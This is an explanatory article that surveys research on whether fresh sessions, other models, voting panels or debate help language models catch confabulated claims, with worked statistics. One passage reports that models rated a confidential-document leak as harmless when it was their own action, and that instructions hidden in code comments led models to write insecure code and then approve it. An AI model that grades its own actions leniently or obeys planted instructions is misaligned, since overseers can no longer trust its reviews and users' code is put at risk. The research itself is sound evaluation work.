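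Models are less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked for a final answer in a second prompt, which either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included made-up advice, presented as coming from another model, that agreed, disagreed or was blank. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the advice blank, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points above its accuracy. With the answer hidden, its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly.

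However, a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily corrected it. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and the advice disagreed with that answer, it switched 85% of the time, and its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the advice justified. A model that can't see its first answer is easily swayed, so a critic told to look for errors might well report some that aren't there.

### Four differences between the two reviews

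Moving a review to a new session changes at least four things together:

- The history disappears, including the reasoning behind the text and usually the user's request.
- The apparent author changes. Chat software labels each message as the user's or the model's. In the original conversation the text has the model's label, but in a new session the user pastes it in, so it has the user's.
- The context gets shorter. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, estimates that a typical working session grows beyond 50,000 tokens (word pieces), compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review, and cites research showing that models use long inputs less reliably.
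- The number of passes may change, because people often run a fresh review on top of a self-review.

Simply comparing the same session with a new one can't show which of these matters. Song's experiment separates some of them, and experiments that vary the apparent author separate others. None of these experiments varies only the length of the context.

### Cross-Context Review

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted 150 errors, five in each text. The five were of different types, including a wrong fact, an internal contradiction and an omission. For the wrong fact in one script, Claude credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

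The same model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. In the self-review, it had the full history of the session. In the second self-review, it stayed in the same session and also had its first review. In the third condition, it had the text and the original request in a fresh session. In Cross-Context Review, it had only the text and a standard review prompt in a fresh session.

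A program compared each listed problem with the planted errors, using line numbers, shared keywords and error type. Song summarises each review with F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that match a planted error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{errors caught}}{\text{flags raised} + \text{errors planted}}$$

A review that raises four flags on a text with five planted errors and catches one of the errors scores 2 / (4 + 5), or 22%. All figures in the table are percentages.

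| Review | F1 | Precision | Catch rate | Factual errors caught | F1 by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 48 | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| One self-review | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 | 50 | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 41 | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Second self-review | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 40 | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The fresh session and the single self-review scored nearly the same. The fresh session raised fewer flags and a larger share of them were right, but it caught slightly fewer errors. On planted factual errors, the type closest to a confabulated claim, it caught about 43 of 90 and the self-review caught 30 of 60. All the scores are low, partly because the program counts flags on real errors that nobody planted as false.

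The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. It tested only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 and clearly beat every other condition, but it wrongly stated that the ranking held in all three runs. While reusing the data for later work, Song found that the script that had written the result files already contained 92% of the third self-review run's findings word for word, so no one could confirm that a model had produced them.

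In the second version, Song excluded the run, which had the lowest score of the three self-review runs (19.4). This raised the self-review average from 24.5 to 27.1 and cut the fresh session's lead from 4.1 points to 1.5. With the run included, the lead would have been statistically significant (p = 0.043). Without it, p is 0.26, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Song therefore withdrew the claim that a fresh session beats a single self-review. The lead over a fresh session that includes the request also narrowly lost significance (p = 0.057).

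Only the fresh session's advantage over the second self-review still holds (p = 0.004). The second self-review scored lowest of all, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come just from looking twice. Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should run it in a new session.

Even this result warrants caution. The two conditions scored the same in the third run. The fresh reviews were often in English and the self-reviews in Korean. Because the matching program looked for Korean keywords, it may have missed some errors that the fresh reviews caught, but the model may also reason better in English, so the net effect of the language difference is unclear. The second self-review was also scored only on its own list of flags, whereas someone who already has one self-review needs to know how many new errors a second look would add.

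Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses the same records to measure how often different reviews catch the same errors. Of the planted errors that at least one of two reviews caught, both caught 59.9% when a fresh review was paired with a self-review, and 52.2% when two fresh reviews were paired. So changing the session made no clear difference to which errors Claude found. Two fresh reviews together caught between 30.0% and 42.7% of all the planted errors, depending on which runs Song paired. In the first run, the self-review and the second self-review together caught 35.3%, within that range.

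### More rounds, more false alarms

A single fresh review misses many errors. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested three ways of adding a second review, using the same model and the same 30 texts. In the first, the second reviewer received the text and the first reviewer's follow-up questions. In the second, it also received answers from another session that played the author. In the third, it received only the text. The table counts the flags from both rounds together.

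| | Flags per text | Planted errors caught (of 5) | False alarms | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6 |
| plus a second with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3 |
| plus a second with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3 |
| plus a second with the text only | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3 |

The second round caught more errors. With questions and answers, the catch rate rose from 53% to 61%. But false alarms rose by 62%, and the second round added about nine false alarms for every new planted error it caught. On half of the texts, it found no new planted errors. The false-alarm counts are upper limits because here too they include any real errors that Claude made while writing the texts.

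The rest of the flags are duplicates, where two flags point to the same planted error. Song counts these against precision, which is harsh on two independent reviewers, who would ideally find the same errors. A single review is still the most precise when duplicates are left out. The share of correct flags is then about 34% for one review, 26% for the version with questions and answers, and 24% for two independent reviews.

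Song's explanation is that reviewers who have already found the easy errors invent problems because they are under pressure to report something new. In one run on a piece of code, the first round caught three planted errors. The second added seven flags, but only one was correct, and the others included style complaints and speculative concerns about performance. In a pilot, some reviewers also started reviewing the conversation about the text instead of the text itself. In one case, three of the four new flags were criticisms of the author's answers. Telling reviewers not to criticise the answers reduced false alarms only slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per text.

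Pressure can't explain the last row of the table, however. The second reviewer in that row saw only the text and couldn't know that it had already been reviewed, yet this version produced the most false alarms. The simpler explanation is that the merged list contains both reviewers' false alarms. Keeping only the problems that both reviewers flag would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

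The one-review baseline in this experiment nominally repeats Cross-Context Review with the same model and texts, but its F1 is 37.6 instead of 28.6. The better matching program that Song credits can't fully explain the difference, because the number of flags per text also rose from 4.5 to 9.3, and a matching program doesn't affect how many problems a reviewer lists. The review prompt was now in Korean, which may have contributed. Some change in set-up moved F1 by nine points, six times the difference between a fresh session and a self-review in the original experiment. The follow-up still cites the advantage over self-review that Song has since withdrawn.

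### The same text under another author's label

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and changed only where it appeared. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked.

The model rated patches in three formats. In the first, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new context. In the second, it appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The new context included a description of the software problem, so the reviewer still had the request, which it lacked in Cross-Context Review.

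When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, so a working patch almost always got a higher rating than a broken one. The AUROC was 0.92 when the patch was its own previous message and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias, and it can be severe in individual cases. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in a program's comments that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve the resulting patch when the patch appeared as its own work.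 Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

When the patch was in a new context, telling the model that it had written the patch itself, or that another model had, usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The text's position in the conversation matters more than its stated author, so a user gains little by pretending in the same conversation that somebody else wrote it.

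The bias also depends on whether the model actually wrote the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. Testing self-review on text the model didn't write will therefore tend to overstate how well self-review works.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a much larger effect in a different situation. Tsui placed a wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The "self-correction blind spot" compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

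$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

On trivial questions such as "What is 1 + 1?", Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in correction rate when the error is its own, is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Across 14 openly available models and three sets of problems, mostly mathematics, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The models could correct these errors, since they did so when the errors came from the user.

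Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary chatbot training examples almost never contain words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a change of mind, but the examples used to train reasoning models are full of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. For the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the conversation and the label showing who wrote the error stayed the same.

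Tsui didn't ask the models to review anything, so the blind spot measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) always asked the model to audit its reasoning. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into that reasoning, and either left it there or repeated it word for word under another label, such as a user's message or a note in the system's memory. The rest of the conversation stayed in place, so the experiment separates the effect of the label from that of the conversation history.

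Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected a wrong step in 5 of 30 arithmetic problems when the step appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 21 of 30 when it also appeared as a memory note. Drawing attention to the step might explain part of that gain, but repeating it inside the model's own reasoning barely helped. Relabelling the step produced a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of models and tasks. Chen and colleagues kept only problems where the model had failed to correct the step before they asked for an audit, so the sample was not random.

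Relabelling had no significant effect on final answers. Models often reached the right result without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. That may be good enough in arithmetic, but someone checking a finished legal brief needs the model to point out the error, because a fake case stays in the brief if the model corrects the mistake only in its reasoning.

Presenting a text as someone else's doesn't guarantee that a model will scrutinize it either. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes how models that can recognize a user's statement as false often leave it uncorrected when the user has asked for a routine task. Chen and colleagues found that their models seldom adopted a false claim from a memory note, but adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%. Someone who pastes a text into a new session should therefore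 explicitly ask for a review and avoid saying that the text is accurate.

### Why the experiments disagree

Separate studies by Khullar, Tsui and Chen and their colleagues find that a model is more critical of a text when it appears outside the model's own turn, while Song finds no reliable gain over a single self-review. Differences between the experiments probably explain much of this disagreement.

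The studies differ partly in whether they asked the model for a review. Tsui's gap is largest for models that carry on writing without a prompt to check, and adding the word "Wait" closes most of it. Song's self-review began with an explicit request, which may have had much the same effect. Khullar and colleagues also asked for a judgement every time, and their gap is moderate, since a model with an AUROC of 0.89 still ranks most patches correctly. Chen and colleagues found large gains even though they asked for an audit, but mainly in models that don't reason at length, and on problems chosen because the model had already failed.

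The errors in Song's experiment were also planted. Claude inserted them in separate sessions after writing the texts, so the conversation that produced a text contained no reasoning in favour of its errors. A model may have built an argument on a real confabulation, so planted errors could hide part of the benefit of a fresh session. The benefit may also depend on the model, since Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 was lenient towards code it had written but Claude wasn't. Song's experiment is also small and noisy, and could easily miss a true advantage of a few points.

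The subject matter is probably the most important difference for confabulated claims. Khullar and colleagues' main results concern code, and Tsui's concern mathematics and logic. In these fields a careful reader can often find an error from the text alone, by tracing the code or redoing the calculation, but rereading a citation cannot show whether a court ever decided the case. When Khullar and colleagues tested question answering, the bias was weaker and less consistent. They attribute this to the models mostly judging answers they had not written, so the bias on a model's own factual claims remains uncertain.

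The case for a fresh session is therefore strong only when the model is able to recognise the error. A new session usually takes little time or money, so it is still a sensible default for a second review. But replacing a self-audit with a fresh session is unlikely to catch many more invented facts.

### What a fresh session cannot remove

A new session uses the same model weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, so any false information or gaps in them remain.

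Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, measured how often a model that had given a wrong answer could give the right one when asked again. They put 200 obscure factual questions to three models and collected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They then asked each question again without the earlier answer in view. The models answered 2 of the 111 correctly.

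The team also tested whether an early mistake keeps a model from stating facts it knows. They replaced the first wrong fact in each answer with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. On these questions, the model apparently knew little that the early mistake had kept it from stating, so a fresh session would have little to recover.

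Tsui reports a similar figure for errors that models had made themselves. When the errors were factual and came back in a user's message, Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 4 of 76 (5%) and Llama-3.1-8B about 14 of 130 (11%). These are small, old models, and a larger one might do better. The 64.5% blind spot, in contrast, was measured on planted errors, most of which the models could correct, whereas a model mostly can't correct its own factual errors.

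Both results count a success only when the model produces the right answer. Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, so neither result measures how many errors the model detects. But a fresh session is no better than the session that wrote the brief at telling an invented court case from an obscure real one.

The text itself can also bias a critic towards accepting a claim. An invented court case looks more plausible when the new session also sees its court, date and docket number. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues gave small models texts that contained one false statement among many true ones. In the longer texts, all but the smallest of the models with the standard design behind today's chatbots repeated the falsehood at least 93% of the time, even on facts they had answered correctly without the text. The prompt told the models to answer only from the text, so the experiment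 didn't test criticism, but it shows how readily a text can override answers a model would otherwise get right. One way to avoid the problem is to ask the new session the underlying question without showing it the claim, and then compare the answers. The VeriFY method trains a model to do this.

Song's own paper illustrates which errors a fresh session tends to catch. Song drafted it with Claude's help and had a separate session review the draft. That session found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between the numbers in the abstract and those in the tables. It missed wrong author names in 7 of the 15 references, three of which had invented co-authors. A later session focused on the references found those errors. The first released version still claimed that Tsui's blind spot grows from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks get harder, and Song later established that these figures are not in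 Tsui's paper. A reviewer can spot a mismatch between an abstract and a table by reading the draft, but has to know the cited paper or look it up to discover that a co-author or statistic is invented.

More fresh sessions of the same model do not solve this, because they share the blind spots that limit the evidence in Brilliant's argument. A different model might not share them. In Song's first run, two fresh Claude reviews together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together caught 56.7%. Part of that gain may reflect GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews.

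## When several models agree on a claim, how likely is it to be true?

A model from another company may have learned a fact that the first model lacks, so a panel can add knowledge where a fresh session of the first model can't. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for asking several judges, even when none of them is very good. If each judge choosing between a right and a wrong answer is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. When each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

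Independence means that when one judge gets a claim wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Language models probably don't meet this condition, even when they vote without conferring, as in all the experiments that follow. They learn from overlapping collections of web text, which repeat the same myths and leave out the same obscure facts. The more often models make the same mistake, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a claim is true.

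### Two judges and one false claim

When two judges both accept a false claim, neither raises an alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and calculate how often it happens:

$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges accept exactly the same false claims. The first term is the share of false claims that both judges would accept if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of the errors, which equals ρ times both standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

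Suppose two judges each accept 30% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 8.4 percentage points, which raises the share to 17.4%. The maximum is 30%, which occurs when both judges accept exactly the same false claims.

An editor would rather know what share of the jointly accepted claims is false, which also depends on how many correct claims both judges accept. The table uses the earlier batch of 100 confabulated and 900 correct claims, with two judges who each accept 30% of the confabulated claims and 90% of the correct ones. It assumes that their errors have the same correlation on both kinds of claim.

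| | Confabulated claims accepted | Correct claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30 | 810 | 1 in 28 |
| Both judges, independent errors | 9 | 729 | 1 in 82 |
| Both judges, correlation 0.4 | 17 | 761 | 1 in 45 |
| Both judges, identical verdicts | 30 | 810 | 1 in 28 |

A second judge whose errors are independent of the first's removes about two thirds of the false claims from the accepted pile, while one whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first's removes a little over a third. If one objection is enough to flag a claim, the second judge also increases the number of correct claims that somebody has to look up, from 90 to 171 if the errors are independent or to 139 if they are correlated.

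### How many independent votes a panel holds

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The task was textual inference, which is closer to checking a claim against a supplied text than to recalling a fact. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer.

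Kohli converts the correlations into a number of votes with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if the correlation is 0 and as one vote if it is 1. On MNLI it was 0.391, so the panel held 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96. If further judges were correlated to the same degree, no number of them could bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

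| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy of its best member (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

The bottom row comes from a simulation in which judges with the same individual error patterns vote independently. The real panel scored well below the simulated one on every dataset, and it beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand.

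All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was right for 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one model gave a different label, the majority label was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but one unanimous label in eleven was wrong. Kohli calculates that with independent judges, only about one unanimous label in 5,000 would have been wrong.

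Some of these errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Rewording the prompt or reversing the label order made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made things slightly worse, with 1.94 effective votes. People share errors too, though apparently less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets.

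### Models from different families

Choosing models from different developers would have done little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

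Gorbett and colleagues studied this question with 15 openly available models from five families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The models judged true and false claims from five datasets, which covered simple statements, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, textual inference and film reviews. To compare families, the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

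With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, different-family pairs had a lower correlation (0.35 compared with 0.42) but slightly more false agreement (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

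The benefit is so small because correlation affects only the second term of the formula, which accounted for about half of the false agreement in this experiment. In the earlier example of two judges who each accept 30% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 20% without changing the correlation reduces it to 9.8%. A more accurate judge from the same company can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes sense to test a particular pair instead of judging it by who developed the models.

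The models' own yes-or-no answers were less reliable than the probes. Two models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, largely because they said "yes" too readily. When the researchers raised each model's threshold for a "yes" until it accepted as many claims as its probe did, false agreement fell to 13.3%. Anyone building a panel should therefore check how often each model accepts claims before considering which company made it.

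### Checking a panel without an answer key

Measuring an error correlation requires knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and show each judge the two statements separately. For example, one pair consists of the claims that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two judges both accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs where this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is therefore a minimum for the judges' false agreement.

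Suppose two judges see 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement. The test detects these six, which shows that false agreement is at least 6%, when it is really 10%. In the other four, both reject the true statement. They contradict neither themselves nor each other, so without an answer key they can't be distinguished from judges who got the pair right.

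After correcting for the models' tendency to say "yes", the test found between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset. It finds less as models become more consistent, because a consistent model makes almost all of its errors without contradicting itself. This means a low result doesn't show that a panel is reliable.

Invented citations could easily pass this test. If two judges treat *Varghese*, the fake ruling from the Avianca brief, as a real case, both will accept that a court decided it and reject the opposite. The statement and its opposite must also be worded so that exactly one is true. "The court in *Varghese* ruled for the airline" and "The court in *Varghese* ruled against the airline" are both false because there was no ruling, so a judge that accepts only one looks consistent but is still wrong.

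Disagreement is also easy to measure without an answer key. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the commercial fact-checking platform Lenz asked five leading models, all with web search, to rate 997 claims from its users on a five-step scale from "True" to "False". All five models gave the same rating to only 37% of the claims. On 23%, at least two models were two or more steps apart, and on 34 claims one model chose "True" and another "False". Nobody established which ratings were right, so the study measures disagreement, not accuracy. When two models give opposite ratings, at least one must be wrong, but the 37% on which all five agreed may also include shared errors. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot's verdict isn't enough.

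### Where mixed panels do better

The best evidence for panels comes from experiments in which the models answer a question themselves rather than judge someone else's claim. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) extends it by drawing the answers from several models and computing the entropy of the whole collection.

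Suppose we ask a model ten times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it names the same wrong protein variant every time. The entropy of the answers is 0, so the wrong answer passes the check. If five of the ten answers come from a second model that names the right variant, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the check can flag the question. If the second model makes the same mistake, the entropy stays at 0.

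The researchers formed teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Each team produced about 40 answers per question in total, and each member also produced the same number alone for comparison. The table shows how well entropy separated right from wrong answers for 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models.

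| Team compared with | Average change in AUROC | Teams that did better |
|---|---|---|
| its best member | +1.8% | 92% |
| its median member | +5.6% | 100% |
| its worst member | +18.8% | 100% |

The gain over even the best member is real but small, and it depends on which models are in the team. When members had to be evenly matched but not necessarily strong, 68% of teams beat their best member. Weak models often disagree with a correct answer, which raises the entropy and produces false alarms. Till and colleagues hypothesize that strong models may benefit more because they repeat their own mistakes more consistently, which leaves more for a teammate to expose. The experiment counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, and the answers were multiple-choice options or mathematical results that a program could compare.

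*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) directly tested whether lower error correlation makes a panel more accurate. Four models from different families each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the reduction therefore came from using a different model, even one from the same developer.

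A panel can also outperform a single model because its members are individually more accurate. To rule this out, Liu compared panels of distinct models with one equally accurate model sampled the same number of times. The distinct models scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That is only four or five of the 30 problems, but it is good evidence that panels benefit from having members that make different errors.

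The accuracy of unanimous answers varied greatly by subject. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, 76.9% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question. Among the shared errors in science, Liu found conventions that every model had applied, such as giving a result in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one.

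The science figure may understate how reliable unanimity is, because something in the set-up may have held the models back. Liu's panel got only 36.9% of all the GPQA questions right. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4.1, an older model, got about 48% in Ding's experiment. Even so, unanimity was clearly more reliable in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, than in subjects where it also has to remember facts, as it does with a birthday or a citation.

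### Better than which member?

Whether a panel appears to help often depends on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't identify which model is right.

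Kohli's results show the same pattern. On MNLI, the panel scored 72.0%, more than four points above its average member (67.5%) but no real improvement on its best member. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues' influential 2024 study in favour of panels used the average judge as its baseline. Liu mostly compares the panel with repeated answers from one model, and accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

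Both baselines are valid. Finding the best member requires questions with known answers in the right subject, which someone checking a text in an unfamiliar field often doesn't have. A panel is a reasonable way for that person to avoid relying on a bad judge. But a law firm that had seen Manrique and colleagues' results would do better to ask Gemini alone than to take a vote of all 15 models.

Panels are more promising when their members are similarly accurate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. The majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the panel's best member on a hard set of questions, and two points less accurate on an easier mixture. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared a mixed panel of three with three answers from the best single model. The mixed panel was more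 accurate by an average of 2.7 points. This fits Till and colleagues' finding that evenly matched teams do best, and it suggests dropping weak judges from a panel instead of relying on the others to outvote them.

A better way of combining votes may also help, but only if it uses more than the votes. Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy and, separately, estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement. The better of these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to choose between the answers of three small models, using information such as the similarity of the answers, the quality of the reasoning and which model wrote each answer. The program was 4.6 points more accurate than the best model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, so the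 vote was less accurate than the best model. The program learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers, so this method also requires an answer key.

### When every model is wrong

Voting among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen tested this limit with 67 models from 21 providers and found that every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%).

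Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal how often this happens. Suppose two panels, each with models A, B and C, answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong in panel 1 | Models that are wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. The error rates and correlations are therefore the same, but the models in panel 1 are all wrong together on one question in four, while those in panel 2 never are. Kohli's number of effective votes would also be the same, since it depends only on pairs. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations of the 67 models, and it predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the real figure. Finding out how often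 a whole panel fails requires counting those failures directly.

The 5.2% may be somewhat too high, because some of the 17 failures may come from the grading program or the answer key. Chen's figures imply that even a perfect choice among 67 models would be right only 94.8% of the time, but Liu reached 95.2% on the full set of 500 problems by taking the most common of several answers from a single Qwen model. Chen used a subset of those problems, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

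The form of the question also changes how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen asked 79 questions from GPQA Diamond both with and without the answer options. There were ten questions (12.7%) that every model got wrong without the options, and none that every model got wrong with them. When dozens of models choose from four options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests understate how often the whole panel fails.

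Free answers have an advantage for detection, however, because models that are all wrong may still give different wrong answers, and the disagreement is a warning. Liu expresses this as

$$P(\text{all } M \text{ agree on a wrong answer}) = s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose four models are all wrong on 5% of questions. If s is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer only 0.05 × 0.5⁴ = 0.3% of the time. In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With s at 0.87, the result is 2.9%. When the models can only accept or reject a claim, there is just one way to be wrong, so s is 1 and the full 5% goes unnoticed.

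This probably partly explains why panels look better in Till's and Liu's experiments, where the models produced answers, than in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, where they judged whether claims were true or false. It also suggests that asking each of three models for Adam Kalai's birthday is a better test than asking them whether he was born on 3 July. Models that don't know his birthday will probably give different dates, but all three might accept a suggested date.

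None of these experiments asked models to judge claims that another model had invented in its own prose, so the error correlation on real confabulations is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing than when models judge the fixed claims used in their study. If no model on the panel has learned an obscure fact, each must judge a claim about it mostly by how plausible it sounds, and models trained on similar text are likely to rate the same claims as plausible.

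Asking an open question also works less well for citations than for birthdays. If somebody asked three other models for a ruling that supports the Avianca lawyers' argument, very probably none of them would name *Varghese*. But they might also leave out many real rulings on the same point, so its absence from their answers would not prove that the case is fake.

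## Does it help if the models discuss a claim before judging it?

In the panels described so far, each model voted without seeing the others' answers. In a discussion, models read one another's answers, and often the reasons for them, and can revise their own before the final vote. One model may share a fact that the others lack. But voting works best when the models' errors are independent, and a model that has read the others' answers may copy them.

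### One round of debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that later studies test. Suppose models A, B and C must decide whether *Varghese*, the invented ruling in the Avianca brief, is a real case.

1. Each model answers in its own session and gives a reason. A and B accept the case because it looks like a typical airline ruling. C rejects it because it recalls no such ruling. A vote at this point would pass the claim by two to one.
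2. A program sends each model the other two answers and asks it to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. Each model answers again. The program counts the new votes or starts another round.

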